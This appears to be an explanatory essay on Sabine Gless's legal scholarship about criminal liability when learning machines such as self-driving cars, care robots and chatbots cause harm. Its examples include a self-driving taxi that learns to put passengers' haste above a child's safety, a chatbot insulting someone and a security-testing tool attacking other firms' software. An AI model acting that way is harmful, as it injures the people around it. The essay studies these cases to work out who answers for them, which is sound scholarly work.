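# Sabine Gless on who is to blame when autonomous machines cause harm

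## The question Gless asks and the criminal law behind it

Sabine Gless is professor of criminal law and criminal procedure at the University of Basel in Switzerland. If a machine that learns from data and chooses its own next steps kills or injures someone, a criminal court may find nobody it can justly punish. Gless has worked on this problem since the mid-2010s. Her usual example is the self-driving car, though she also uses search engines and care robots. She wrote much of this work with co-authors, who share the views in it.

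Gless took up her chair at the University of Basel in 2005 after eight years at a Max Planck institute, according to the university's *About the person* page. Since 2023 she has also headed a Max Planck research group on algorithmic profiling and automated decisions in criminal justice. Before she turned to autonomous machines, her books dealt largely with evidence and cross-border prosecution. She told Hafner (2016), in *Who should be punished if a child is run over*, an interview for the university's magazine, that she began thinking about machines after computer science students asked questions in her lecture on internet law.

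Gless's work on this question starts with a German essay she wrote with Thomas Weigend of the University of Cologne, Gleß and Weigend (2014), *Intelligente Agenten und das Strafrecht* ("Intelligent agents and criminal law"; the journal prints her name with the German ß). The University of Basel (2026) lists translations of it into Chinese, Portuguese and Serbian. Two years later Emily Silverman of the Max Planck Institute in Freiburg joined them for an article in English, Gless, Silverman and Weigend (2016), *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* In November 2018 Gless addressed the Council of Europe's committee on crime problems as Special Rapporteur, and she later served as general rapporteur for a feasibility study by the Council of Europe (2020). She edited the Cambridge volume *Human–Robot Interaction in Law and Its Narratives* (2024) with Helena Whalen-Bridge of the National University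 of Singapore, and a German collection on artificial intelligence in criminal justice, published in 2025, with Dorotea Avedisian.

### Damages and punishment

When a machine injures someone, civil liability determines who pays damages, while criminal liability determines whom the state may punish. Unlike an order to pay damages, punishment expresses blame.

Civil law can deal with learning machines fairly easily. Gless and colleagues report that private lawyers have proposed making the machine itself liable, perhaps without proof of fault, and paying victims from a fund or an insurance scheme. Private law has long made companies pay for damage, so making a robot liable would not be a great novelty. A legislature could also choose strict liability. Gless explained to Hafner that a drone's manufacturer would then owe damages for all the harm the drone causes, even if the manufacturer had made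 no mistake.

In that interview, Gless used the example of a care robot to explain why she would not leave the whole matter to civil law. The robot throws an elderly patient on to the floor instead of lifting him into bed, and possibly kills him. After a death, she said, one cannot simply agree on a sum and pay it, because "society won't stand for that".

There is some evidence for this claim about public feeling. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2023) analysed the answers of 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany who read about a military pilot bombing surrendering soldiers. The pilot was human in some versions and an AI system in others. Respondents strongly wanted someone to bear the blame. They were also quite willing to blame the machine, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it. The first finding fits what Gless says,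 though a war crime is a deliberate killing and people may feel differently about a traffic accident. The second is awkward because it suggests that people may blame a machine, which no court can punish.

In her remarks to the Council of Europe committee, Gless (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact on CDPC Work*, counted tort, contract, insurance and administrative law among the tools for regulating automated driving, and insisted that lawyers consider them together with criminal liability. Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez (2024), *Discussion Paper on Criminal Liability Related to AI systems*, which she wrote for the same committee with the Spanish judge Alfonso Peralta Gutiérrez, raises the option of a narrow exemption from criminal liability that would leave civil and administrative liability unchanged. A victim could then receive compensation even if nobody had committed a crime.

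### Intent and negligence

A person acts with intent, roughly, when she means to cause the harm or knows that her act will cause it. Intentional crimes committed with robots are legally easy because the law needs no new concept to deal with them. If a programmer writes software to make a robot injure somebody, Gless and colleagues treat the programmer as the offender and the robot as her tool, however clever it is.

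Negligence is where the trouble lies. A negligent person wants no harm at all; she causes foreseeable harm because she fails to take the care that was due. German law requires four things before it punishes her, and each of them matters for machines:

1. Her conduct caused the harm.
2. She could have foreseen it. Suppose someone touches a wire that sets off a bomb through a connection nobody could see. She has caused an explosion and committed no crime, since she had no reason to expect one.
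3. She failed to take the care necessary to avert the harm. A train driver who cannot stop in time for a child on the tracks is not negligent, even if he sees exactly what is about to happen.
4. The law can treat the result as her doing. Lawyers call this step attribution, and it takes more than bare causation.

Gless and colleagues illustrate the fourth condition, the least intuitive, with a careless driver who injures a man in a traffic accident. If the man dies of his injuries in hospital, the law attributes the death to the driver. But suppose an arsonist sets fire to the hospital and the man dies in the flames. He would not have been there without the accident, yet the law may well not attribute his death to the driver, because it no longer looks like the driver's doing. The limits of this reasoning are unsettled. German scholars have argued over whether someone who carelessly leaves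 a loaded gun in a public place should always be cleared of responsibility for a later shooting because the gunman acted intentionally.

A further condition, blameworthiness (*Schuld*), limits punishment to those who are able to choose right over wrong.

### Why learning machines strain the scheme

All of this presupposes a person who can foresee roughly what might go wrong and do something about it. That assumption holds well enough for ordinary machines. A textbook case is a manufacturer who sells a car when they could have known that its brakes fail in bad weather.

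Gless is interested in a different kind of machine, which Gleß and Weigend distinguish from simpler devices. The developer of a pocket calculator has fixed both the input and how it is processed. A robotic lawnmower takes in varied data from the garden through its sensors but processes the data by rules that its developer has permanently fixed. An intelligent agent, a term Gless borrows from computer science, works out for itself how to reach a goal that people have set. It looks for patterns in large amounts of data, responds to them on its own, and stores the results for later decisions.

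According to the essay, an autonomous agent's conduct becomes unpredictable in two ways. The agent may meet a situation for which its programmers provided no suitable response, or it may choose an action based on its own "experience". For example, a self-driving car may misread a half-legible traffic sign by analogy with similar signs it has met before. Nobody can predict whether or when this will happen, and the developers cannot fully reconstruct the decision afterwards. An engineer may therefore discover only after a series of accidents that the car misses right-of-way signs in certain light.

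One of the essay's examples is Google's autocomplete function, which had joined the name of a former German president's wife to words such as "escort service". Gleß and Weigend remark that banning those words would not by itself teach the system to avoid "call girl". The example has aged, since a current language model easily makes that connection, but the broader argument does not depend on it. Even when a machine generalises better, no one can list its choices beforehand. Gleß and Weigend call this lack of control the reverse side of the machine's value, because people build learning machines to handle situations no one has planned for.

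The maker, meaning whoever designs, programs, produces or markets the machine, knows that it will sometimes act in unplanned ways and that somebody may get hurt, but does not know how. Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez call this the "negligence dilemma", and the 2016 article had already described it without using that term. One could conclude that the maker is never negligent, because the machine acted by itself, or always negligent, because some harm was foreseeable from the start. The second conclusion would in effect impose strict liability.

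Whether the harm was foreseeable depends on how specifically it is described. Anyone can foresee that a self-driving car may injure a pedestrian, but nobody can foresee that it will classify a particular shape in a particular light as something other than a person. Courts seldom have to choose between such descriptions in traditional negligence cases, because a person who knows about bad brakes knows both that an accident could happen and how. Gless and her co-authors reject both extreme answers and look for a duty of care between them.

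That duty is hard to define. Gless described to Hafner a case in which someone has died, but the manufacturer and the programmer can prove that they worked to the latest scientific and technical standards and made no mistakes. The third condition of negligence is then not met, regardless of what they could foresee.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a situation in which a machine causes serious harm and no one can justly hold the machine or any human responsible for it. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in a paper he published while working at the computing centre of the University of Kassel.

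In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias bases responsibility on control. He holds that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she knows the relevant facts and can freely choose among courses of action. With ordinary products, control passes from manufacturer to user along with the instructions, which may just be common knowledge. A man who burns down his house with a candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault because people don't expect candles to explode when they use them.

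A machine that keeps learning after it is sold upsets this division. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that records how easily it crosses different kinds of ground, uses those records to steer, and falls into a hole. Its operators on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the decision that led to the fall was based on data the rover gathered on Mars. In another of his cases, which is close to Gless's concerns, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery and collides with a small child while running through the apartment.

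Matthias also explains why more careful programming will not remove the problem. A programmer can inspect and correct every line of a conventional program, but a neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can interpret directly, so its trainers have to infer its behaviour from tests. If the system learns by trial and error while in use, those test results go out of date, and errors are part of how it improves. He accepts that the overall error rate may be known, but denies that this statistic settles who is responsible.

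Kneer and Christen reduce the argument for responsibility gaps to two premises. The first is that self-learning machines cannot bear moral responsibility for what they do. The second is that in certain situations no programmer, user or owner can justly bear it either. Anyone who denies that such gaps exist has to reject at least one premise.

Gless agrees that some fatal accidents are nobody's fault, as the law already accepts. She gave Hafner the example of a ski instructor who assesses the avalanche risk carefully, takes a group out, and loses a student to a block of snow. Many would not blame him. A robot is different, she said, because people have consciously given a machine the power to make decisions that may do damage. Unlike the snow, a robot has makers, and this is a good reason to look harder at them, but it does not show that any of them did anything wrong.

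Gless and Matthias also use the idea differently. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, and he concludes that there is a gap because makers lack control and blaming them would be unjust. Gless and colleagues write only about criminal law and treat the gap as a danger to avoid. If the law cannot punish the robot and also excuses everyone behind it, no one answers to victims for serious harm, and public support for robots may collapse. They count this as a reason against excusing makers in every case. Matthias would presumably object that the need for a culprit does not make anyone guilty, and a criminal lawyer could hardly disagree, so the case against the makers has to rest on something they did or failed to do.

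In their 2019 German essay *Subsumtionsautomat 2.0*, Gless and Wohlers point out that criminal duties and penalties on the road have mainly applied to drivers, and they ask whether a gap opens when there are no human drivers.

### A child in front of a self-driving car

Gless and colleagues test their ideas on German law because its limits on who can be punished are so strict that a solution that works there should work anywhere. German criminal doctrine has roots in nineteenth-century idealist philosophy and, up to 2016, did not allow any non-human to be punished, including corporations. They compare it with United States law, which has allowed corporations to be punished for more than a century and might be extended to robots in a similar way.

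Their central example is a self-driving car that runs over a small child because its sensors misinterpret the surroundings and fail to identify the child as a human being.

The authors give no further facts, such as the weather, any earlier reports of similar failures, or whether anyone was sitting behind the wheel, all of which a court would want to know. On the facts given, nobody intended the injury, so negligence is the only charge worth considering. The car clearly caused the injury. It is an open question whether any human could have foreseen this particular failure and had neglected some precaution against it, and whether the law should attribute the result to that person or regard it as the car's own doing.

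The article's question concerns the producer, the programmer and the owner, whom it groups together as the "operator". But someone may also have been in the car. When the article appeared, Germany allowed automatic driving functions only if a person in the vehicle could take over in an emergency, and American rules likewise called for a licensed driver ready to step in. A prosecutor would therefore have to consider whether the car, its maker or the person on board could be charged over the injured child.

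## Why she says a machine cannot be guilty

Gless rules out charging the car itself, even though its own misreading of the road injured the child. She told Hafner that robots are not legal persons and that no court can convict them. She, Silverman and Weigend give the reasons in their 2016 article, where they ask whether a robot can act, whether anyone can blame it for what it does, and whether punishing it would make sense.

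Gless and colleagues start with what philosophers have meant by a person. For John Locke, a person is conscious of her past and accepts her past actions as hers. For Immanuel Kant, a person knows that her own will caused each act and that she could have held back. A robot may learn and surprise its makers, but it is not aware of being free, does not see itself as having a past and a future, and cannot grasp what a right or an obligation is. This would settle the question if states punished only persons in Locke's or Kant's sense. But many states also punish companies, so Gless and colleagues then ask whether a robot could be a suitable target for punishment without being a person.

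### Can a robot act?

Criminal law punishes acts, and German scholars disagree about what an act is. On a "thin" definition, an act is any physical movement that no other agent has conclusively determined. On a "thick" definition, an actor must also be able to set its own goals.

Suppose a self-driving car detects another vehicle approaching a junction and does not stop, because it has learned from similar junctions that it has the right of way. No engineer made that choice for that junction, so the car has acted on the thin definition. It has not acted on the thick one, because somebody else chose the destination and the car only worked out how to get there. Gless and colleagues leave open whether such a choice comes from the car's "own" will or only from its programming, and they expect that people may one day credit machines with a will. They state more firmly that the robots they knew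 could not set goals and were unaware of the social consequences of what they did.

The act test therefore decides little by itself. A dog chasing a cat passes the thin version, and no modern court tries dogs.

### Can anyone blame it?

Blameworthiness is a constitutional principle in Germany. The country's constitutional court said in 2009 that not even a constitutional amendment could abolish it, because it follows from human dignity. The classic account of what it requires comes from a 1952 judgment of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court. The judges held that adults are capable of free and responsible moral self-determination. They can decide for the right and against the wrong and can adapt their conduct to the law, so the law may blame them when they fail to. Gless and colleagues conclude that even highly intelligent robots cannot be blameworthy in this sense,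 because they carry out tasks as programmed and lack this capacity.

Some neuroscientists doubt that humans have free will either. The authors answer that social life, including the law, assumes that people act freely unless they are immature or mentally ill, whatever brain research may find. That is a reasonable answer, but it makes human guilt depend on an assumption that nobody has proved, and a critic can ask why the law should not make the same assumption about machines.

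Other German scholars hold a functional view of guilt. They think that a court convicts a thief to restore public trust in the rule she broke, which her theft called into question, rather than to judge her use of free will. Gless and colleagues argue that robots cannot be guilty on this view either, even though it does not require free will. Only someone who can take part in a debate about norms can challenge one. When a four-year-old walks out of a shop with a toy, nobody starts to wonder whether theft is still forbidden. Taking part in the debate requires the ability to look back on one's actions and judge them by a moral standard. Society may restrain someone who cannot do this, but there is little point in calling that person guilty, and Gless and colleagues think the same is true of a robot.

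Gless made the requirement more exact in *Von der Verantwortung einer E-Person* ("On the responsibility of an e-person", 2017), which she wrote alone. An agent must be able to examine its own wishes, for example by asking whether it would be better not to want chocolate. She imagines a self-driving taxi that hurried passengers have often rated poorly over the past six months. No child has ever run in front of it, so it learns to put a passenger's haste above caution towards a child playing at the roadside, and one day it runs a child over. The taxi can adjust to its ratings, but it cannot question whether they deserve that much weight. Gless also expects criminal law to require a general grasp of what is forbidden, which a car would lack if it had mastered every traffic rule but nothing else.

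### Can a court punish it?

A fine would not punish a robot, because a robot owns nothing, or at least cannot know that it owns anything. Its owner or a liability fund would pay instead. Destroying the robot might look like an execution to people, but a machine with no will to live does not lose what a condemned person loses. In either case, Gless and colleagues say, the robot cannot connect what happens to it with anything it did wrong.

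People can still correct a robot. Gless remarks that a car that habitually breaks traffic rules could be given driving lessons, and that a very aggressive one could be given anti-violence training or taken off the road. She classes these as "measures", which in continental European law protect the public without expressing blame. For something to count as punishment, offenders must understand that they did wrong and that this is why they suffer, and the public must be able to tell the punishment from a mere safeguard. Even a drastic software recall does not meet that standard.

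### Companies and electronic persons

German critics of corporate punishment say that a company cannot act or recognise that its conduct is wrong. Much the same objection could apply to robots. Yet under American federal law, a company is guilty if an employee commits a crime on its behalf, for its benefit and within the scope of the job. For certain crimes, some states also require the involvement of a senior manager. Switzerland fines a company up to five million francs if poor organisation makes it impossible to trace an offence to an individual. Germany imposes only administrative fines on companies.

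So a legal system can punish something that is not human, but this does not settle the case of robots, for two reasons. First, when a company commits a crime, a human being has usually acted and can know that the act is wrong. A robot has no such person inside it, and Gless herself warns against imagining a little one there. Second, the penalty works differently. Gless and colleagues point out that a corporate fine is aimed at people with a stake in the company, such as shareholders and managers. Gless adds that a fine plausibly hurts a business that exists to make a profit, although American cases against European firms have shown how large the sum must be before anyone takes it seriously. A fine on a robot would fall on an owner who may have done nothing wrong.

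The authors do not say whether the German objections are valid for companies. According to *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law* (2024), Weigend later proposed holding companies, not their robots, criminally liable for harm the robots cause.

Some lawyers would give robots their own legal status as "electronic persons", or e-persons. In one version, described in Horizons' *What happens if a chatbot instigates a murder?*, manufacturers and owners would have to deposit money that they would forfeit if the robot did damage. The European Parliament has debated the idea, and robotics researchers opposed it in an open letter, calling it premature. *Philosophische Überlegungen zur Verantwortung von KI* (Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin, 2022) rejected the concept on philosophical grounds.

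Gless sees the e-person mainly as a way to pay damages. Civil law needs a source of money and the right incentives for producers, buyers and users, and it can create an e-person for that purpose. She thinks criminal law may well differ from civil law on this point, because a robot with its own bank account would still have no conscience.

### What would reopen the question

Gless and colleagues limit their rejection of machine guilt to intelligent agents "as we know them in 2016". If machines acquired self-reflection and something like a conscience, lawyers might have to reconsider whether they are persons. They suggest that programmers could give a robot a system of merits and demerits for its decisions. If the robot could recognise an action as undesirable, people could "blame" it in an adapted sense. It would then have to learn to associate certain changes in its surroundings with the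 wrongness of its earlier acts, a stage they thought was a long way off.

The sketch fits badly with the rest of their argument. A robot that deducts points for hitting pedestrians rates the collision as negative, but few people would say it has a conscience or decides freely between right and wrong. The authors accept that the concept of guilt would have to change, but they don't say how much of the 1952 judgment would still apply.

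Gless returned to the problem in "Personalität und Schuld von KI-Systemen – What if?" ("Personhood and guilt of AI systems"), an essay in *Schuldgrundsatz* (2024), a volume on the blameworthiness principle from a 2022 workshop. Schiemann's review of the volume, *Wolfgang Wohlers/Kurt Seelmann (Hrsg.): Schuldgrundsatz* (2025), describes the essay as a thought experiment about prosecuting robots. Gless now treats legal personality as the minimum condition for guilt. She finds that the traditional concept of guilt cannot support a guilty robot and that only a pragmatic, functional concept could allow for one. Even with that concept, she has no solution to the problem that AI systems do not feel punishment.

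She runs the experiment because humans can lose control of autonomous machines. According to Schiemann's summary of the essay, the law can attribute a robot's conduct to the person behind it only while that person controls it. If the system slips out of human control, the person can be blamed only for having created an uncontrollable risk. Lawyers who wanted to prosecute the machine instead would first need rules for deciding which systems count as legal persons. They would then need an equivalent of guilt that justifies prosecution and limits it. Only then could they borrow much from corporate criminal law, where countries that already prosecute companies would have a head start.

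Gless and Salomé Eriksson go a little further in their introduction to *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Strafrechtspflege* (Gless and Avedisian 2026), a collection that appeared late in 2025. They still find robot punishment hard to reconcile with blameworthiness, but add that such principles can change, as when Switzerland made companies punishable despite its older doctrine. The same could happen with AI if the law recognised e-persons and people came to see certain acts as the system's own, such as a chatbot insulting someone of its own accord or a security-testing tool attacking other firms' software. Legislators would then have to devise trials, penalties and rules of conduct for machines. For now, Gless and Eriksson think the law is very unlikely to recognise AI systems as having a will of their own.

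Gless's 2016 work emphasized what a robot lacks. By 2025 she was paying more attention to what society comes to believe about the robot, which brings her views closer to those of her main critics.

### Guilt as something society assigns

In *Guilty Robots?* (2018), Monika Simmler and Nora Markwalder, criminal lawyers at the University of St. Gallen, try to rework the concept of culpability so that it could one day apply to a robot. They observe that nobody can prove that a human being has free will. Courts attribute it to defendants because people generally treat one another as free. They argue that the same is true of consciousness and self-reflection. Gless and Weigend deny that a robot is aware of its freedom, but the law does not establish that awareness in human defendants either.

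For Simmler and Markwalder, whether a robot can be guilty depends on how people react when it lets them down. If a bridge collapses, engineers change how they build, but if a neighbour steals, people go on insisting that neighbours must not steal, and punishment backs up their insistence. A robot could be guilty once people responded to its misdeeds as they respond to the neighbour's. It would hardly matter whether the robot felt the punishment, because punishment works mainly as a symbol. Markwalder told Horizons that punishing a robot would show that nobody may kill and go unpunished, "not even a robot", and suggested restricting its computing capacity or scrapping it.

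They agree with Gless that no existing robot is guilty. They also doubt that e-person status would help in criminal law, because they think society would have to treat robots as persons first, and the status could not make it do so.

Their argument does weaken the reply to the neuroscientists, because if the law may assume without proof that humans are free, the lack of proof for robots cannot be decisive. But Gless can answer that evidence can defeat the assumption. Courts drop it for young children and people with severe mental illness because they lack certain abilities. The law thus attributes freedom at least roughly according to real abilities, and anyone who wants to extend that attribution to robots needs some evidence that robots have the same abilities.

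She can also say that people are mistaken when they treat a machine as guilty. Simmler and Markwalder acknowledge the warning she and Weigend gave about the Eliza effect, the tendency to misread a program's responses as if a person had produced them. They reply that humans misunderstand one another too, but misreading a person does not make that person guilty. Kneer and Christen found that people are willing to blame a machine. If guilt is a social attribution, this is some evidence that a machine can be guilty, but on Gless's account it may only show how easily people make the mistake.

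Another reply is that blameworthiness serves to limit what the state may do to people. If guilt is whatever maintains trust in the rules, a strong public need for a culprit might be enough to establish guilt. Simmler and Markwalder insist that attribution is not arbitrary, but the limits they offer come from the same social need. Gless addresses this danger more directly by requiring that any substitute for guilt also restrict prosecution.

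A functional view does not require treating robots as guilty any time soon. According to Schiemann, Wolfgang Wohlers considers such a view in the same volume as Gless's essay and still finds no good reason to make robots punishable now or in the foreseeable future. He would rather re-examine when the law attributes harm to the people who use AI. Gless likewise told Horizons that there were more pressing issues than punishing machines.

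### Today's language models

Current language models can discuss a moral dilemma at length, and can refuse a request and explain why, which no robot could do in 2016. The following application of the 2016 tests to these models is not Gless's own.

Little has changed on the act test. Neither the developer nor the user conclusively determines what a model writes, or which steps it takes when it works as an agent with access to other software. It meets the thin definition if producing text or running a program counts as movement. The thick definition is harder to meet because, although a model sets itself many intermediate goals, it usually does so to complete a task that somebody gave it.

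The models make a difference on the question of blame. When asked about an earlier answer, a model can often label it wrong and name the norm it broke. That arguably meets the adapted standard in the 2016 article, under which a machine need only recognise its action as undesirable, but it does not show that the model meets the 1952 standard. A system trained on a vast amount of human writing would produce expressions of remorse whether or not it had anything like a conscience, so they are weak evidence of one.

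Language models also take part, in a literal sense, in debates about norms every day, as the functional view requires. But when a chatbot gives dangerous advice, people mostly demand that the company fix it. They treat the chatbot as a faulty product and hold the company responsible, so by Simmler and Markwalder's criterion the model is not yet guilty of anything.

Punishment remains the hardest test for a machine to pass. A model can generate an explanation of what a fine is for, but nobody has shown that a fine or deletion would be bad for it in the way punishment is bad for a person. Retraining may change its behaviour without leaving it any memory of the offence. It is also unclear what a court would punish, because many copies of the same model run at once, and shutting down the copy that did the harm would leave the others running.

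## When makers are to blame and which harm society must bear

Since no court can convict the robot, a prosecutor has to look at the people behind it. Blame is easy to assign when someone knowingly uses a robot to do harm. In the collection edited by Gless and Avedisian, Gless and Eriksson give the examples of an attacker who uses a self-driving car as a weapon and someone who manipulates a face recognition system to get a particular person arrested.

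In October 2026 police in Cologne seized a robot that had touched a 16-year-old girl's buttocks while two teenagers allegedly filmed and streamed the scene, according to ABC News' *Police confiscate robot that groped 16-year-old girl* (2026). The teenagers were suspects but had not been charged, and investigators were examining whether the robot had followed a program or live commands.

The tool rule is harder to apply to offences that the law defines by bodily contact. Tatjana Hörnle, who wrote the opening chapter of the volume edited by Gless and Whalen-Bridge, asks whether someone can commit a sexual offence by making a robot touch the victim. She thinks so, because she considers penetration of the victim's body decisive, whether or not the offender's body is involved. That reason does not obviously cover touching without penetration. Hörnle accepts that lawyers will have to work out the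 answer separately for each crime.

### The tiger and the carmaker

Negligence is a harder question. Gless and colleagues reject the claim that a maker is never liable because the machine acted on its own. They compare the maker to a zoo manager who lets a tiger out of its cage. If the tiger kills people in the street, the manager cannot excuse himself by saying that tigers are wild and uncontrollable, because that was the reason to keep the cage shut. A machine's unpredictability likewise gives its maker a reason to take more care.

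Comparing the maker of a self-driving car to a zoo manager who releases a tiger implies a stricter rule than the paper defends. The manager's duty is simply not to release the tiger, and a maker with the same duty could never sell the car. Unlike a loose tiger, which benefits nobody, self-driving cars may reduce accidents and help elderly and disabled people get around.

Gless and colleagues cite those benefits to argue against the opposite extreme, which would make the maker liable for every injury. They argue that robots would soon disappear from the market if makers could be punished despite taking the greatest possible care. They also note that manufacturers of ordinary cars create deadly risks too. In 2014, 3,377 people died in traffic accidents in Germany, and human error caused most of those accidents.

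### Duties before and after the sale

Gless and her co-authors draw most of the duties they place on makers from existing German law on unsafe products, which began as civil law and now largely applies in criminal cases too. Before selling a product, makers must ensure it meets current scientific and technical standards and test its safety adequately. After the sale, they must keep monitoring customers' reports and react immediately if the product hurts someone. Depending on the danger, they may have to warn customers, recall the product for repair or stop selling it. The leading criminal case, from 1990, concerned a leather spray that its makers kept on the market after users had fallen ill.

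A producer who neglects these duties may be guilty of causing injury or death by omission, even if selling the product was legal. The crime is intentional if she knew of the risk and otherwise negligent. Gless has called the producer's obligation a "dormant duty to act", which takes effect when reports of harmful incidents arrive.

That idea makes the problem of foreseeability somewhat easier. Perhaps no engineer can predict on the day of the sale that the car will fail to recognize a certain shape as a person, but she can predict it after three reports of that same mistake.

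Gless and colleagues would handle some robot accidents through ordinary product liability. In one, a South Korean woman was napping on the floor when her robot vacuum cleaner sucked up her hair, probably because one of its preset algorithms failed to treat hair as an obstacle. In the United States she would have to prove a defect in design or manufacture, or inadequate instructions or warnings. A criminal conviction there would require a gross departure from reasonable care. American law also requires less of makers after the sale. More than thirty states recognise some duty at that stage, but courts have repeatedly refused to make manufacturers update products they have already sold.

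### Whose doing is the harm?

A maker who broke one of these duties could still argue that the harm was the car's doing, because a robot's "decision" may break the chain of attribution, as the arsonist's fire does in the hospital example. A car that suddenly swerves on to the pavement may well seem to a bystander to have made its own choice.

Gless and colleagues give two reasons against a general exemption for makers. First, the swerve may come from careless programming, despite appearances. Second, a court can't convict a robot as it could an arsonist, so breaking the chain from maker to harm would open a responsibility gap.

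The point about appearances is sound, but it helps only if somebody was in fact careless. The point about the gap is a policy reason, and it cannot by itself make the maker responsible for the car's swerve. A better reason, which the paper doesn't spell out, is that the maker's duties exist to guard against exactly this kind of behaviour, just as the zoo manager's duties exist to guard against the tiger's, so the manager could not escape blame by saying that the tiger had intervened.

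Makers might also argue that robots are a normal risk of life. If a man persuades someone to walk in the forest and a falling tree kills that person, German law does not attribute the death to the man, even if he secretly hoped for it. In 2016 Gless and her co-authors did not think robots were a normal risk, because the public did not yet meet dangerous robots every day and did not have to put up with them. Whoever released one therefore created an exceptional risk.

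They expected this to change. It arguably already had with search engines, whose users know that the companies store their data and may misuse it. Once self-driving cars were an everyday part of traffic, makers would be held responsible only for preventable errors in building, programming or operating them.

Familiarity seems a poor reason to excuse anyone, since drunk drivers are familiar too. A company also decides to put cars on the road and earns money from them, whereas nobody decides to make a tree fall. It seems more relevant to ask whether the risk is worth taking and whether the company has done what it could to reduce it.

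### The proposal

Gless and colleagues' main proposal comes closer to this, and it does not depend on people getting used to robots. Normally, nobody may expose others to a risk she cannot control. They would relax that rule for the makers of at least some robots. A maker would have to use the best available knowledge and technology in manufacturing, programming, testing and monitoring, and watch closely how the machine goes on learning. If she did all this, she would meet her duty of care, even though everyone knows that some danger remains.

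This remaining danger is the residual risk. If the machine's learning leads it to hurt someone, the law would attribute the harm to "society", which has agreed to accept such risks in return for the benefits. Gless and her co-authors considered reaching the same result by treating the maker's risk-taking as legally justified, but they recognized that it would be hard to tell someone hit by an out-of-control car that the harm done to him was justified.

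Gless and her co-authors argue that how much risk society should accept from a robot depends on how useful the robot is. They would apply stricter standards to toys than to self-driving cars, so a toy and a car that posed the same remaining danger could be treated differently. They leave each society to decide which risks to exempt from criminal liability.

Suppose that before the self-driving car failed to recognise the child, several customers had reported that their cars braked late for small children, and the company filed the complaints away and kept selling the cars. Those reports gave the company a duty to find the cause. If neither mishandling nor outside interference explained the failures, it had to reprogram the cars or take them off the market. The people responsible could be guilty of negligent or even intentional injury, even though the car had taught itself to make the mistake.

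Now suppose the company tested the car thoroughly and followed up on every customer report, and nothing like this had happened before. Then nobody has committed a crime, and the child is the victim of a socially accepted risk. But if the company does nothing about the accident and another child is hurt, its managers can no longer say they had no warning.

The proposal closes most of the responsibility gap, because a maker who skimps on testing, ignores complaints or delays a recall cannot escape blame by pointing to the machine. Gless and her co-authors knowingly leave the rest open, because closing it would mean punishing people who had done everything the law required.

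The rule on withdrawal may limit some of this tolerance. As the authors state it, a producer must take the car off the market if isolated malfunctions cannot be blamed on mishandling or third parties and reprogramming does not fix them. Learning machines should be expected to have such faults occasionally, and a car that has one may still hurt fewer people than human drivers do. Read literally, the rule would require the producer to withdraw that car. The authors do not say how many incidents would trigger withdrawal, or how serious they must be.

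### What changed after 2016

Gless and Eriksson keep the tiger example and most of the argument in their introduction to the Gless and Avedisian collection, but their examples now come mainly from police work and the courts. They call the negligence dilemma "foreseeable unforeseeability". If every conceivable harm counts as foreseeable, foreseeability no longer protects anyone from a charge of negligence, and liability for negligence depends entirely on the duty of care. They think it would be unfair for those who benefit from an innovation to shift all its risks to producers and programmers, and equally unjust to let anyone profit from automation while exempt from criminal law.

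They are less certain about attribution than the 2016 article was. In one of their examples, a faulty voice comparison puts an innocent person in jail. A programmer who wrote part of the software could say that society wanted the system despite its known error rate, that her contribution was too small to matter, or that the system made the mistake.

Gless and Eriksson take the last defence fairly seriously. If a program that transcribes handwritten police reports makes one error in 100,000 cases and doesn't repeat it, an observer will probably attribute the mistake to the machine rather than to a programmer. They accept that a machine's autonomy might matter for attribution even though no court can punish the machine, and this concession weakens the 2016 argument from the gap. They still think the chain would break only if the system's action counted as an autonomous act, which they consider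 very unlikely for now.

Gless and Eriksson also treat the normal risks of life as a more open question. Everyone now knows that a chatbot may invent things, so someone has to decide whether only the user must check its answers or the provider may have to as well. They want society to settle this politically. Society would also have to choose what human standard to measure machines against, such as an average person or an outstanding one.

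In the newer text, Gless and Eriksson are more doubtful that criminal law can hold people responsible in practice. A prosecutor has to prove that a particular person's contribution caused the harm and that this person was at fault, which is difficult when many people build, train and run a complex system. Officials who use the system are usually liable for their work only if they acted with intent. The person wrongly jailed could seek compensation under Swiss law, but Gless and Eriksson expect such claims to be very hard to enforce.

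Gless and Eriksson therefore look to a new mix of regulation that combines data protection, product safety and fundamental rights. Data protection alone is not enough, partly because it is meant to limit data collection, while a reliable, non-discriminatory system needs a great deal of data. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to document and monitor them, and Gless and Eriksson hope that defendants can use those records to challenge evidence produced by AI. Prosecutors could presumably also use them to find out which warnings a company had received. However, the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

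### Do self-driving cars reduce harm?

The bargain with society makes sense only if the machines do more good than harm. In 2016 Gless and colleagues could say only that self-driving cars *might* reduce accidents, but there is now evidence that driverless taxis do. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues compared the crash rates of Waymo's driverless taxis over 56.7 million miles with those of human drivers in the same areas. The taxis had about 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and about 85 per cent fewer that caused suspected serious injuries or worse.

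The figure for pedestrians matters most here because, on these numbers, people on foot gain too, which counters the obvious complaint that the bargain gives passengers the benefits while pedestrians bear the risk. But the researchers worked for Waymo, and the distance was too short to compare deaths, since American drivers have only a little more than one fatal accident per hundred million miles. The result also covers only one company's cars in a few cities. It supports accepting the residual risk of those cars, but another maker would have to show that its own are as safe.

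### Will victims accept it?

Even a good bargain may leave a victim's family wanting someone to be punished, and compensation does not satisfy that wish. In *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argues that as machines take over more tasks, they will cause more of the harm for which people want retribution, yet the machines are not fitting targets and their makers often will not deserve punishment. He calls this a "retribution gap" and worries that people will look for scapegoats or lose trust in the law.

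Gless and colleagues would tell the family that no particular person did wrong and that the harm came from a risk society had accepted. If society welcomes the convenience and safety of self-driving cars, they say, it should also accept that the cars' unexpected actions will harm random victims, if perhaps very rarely.

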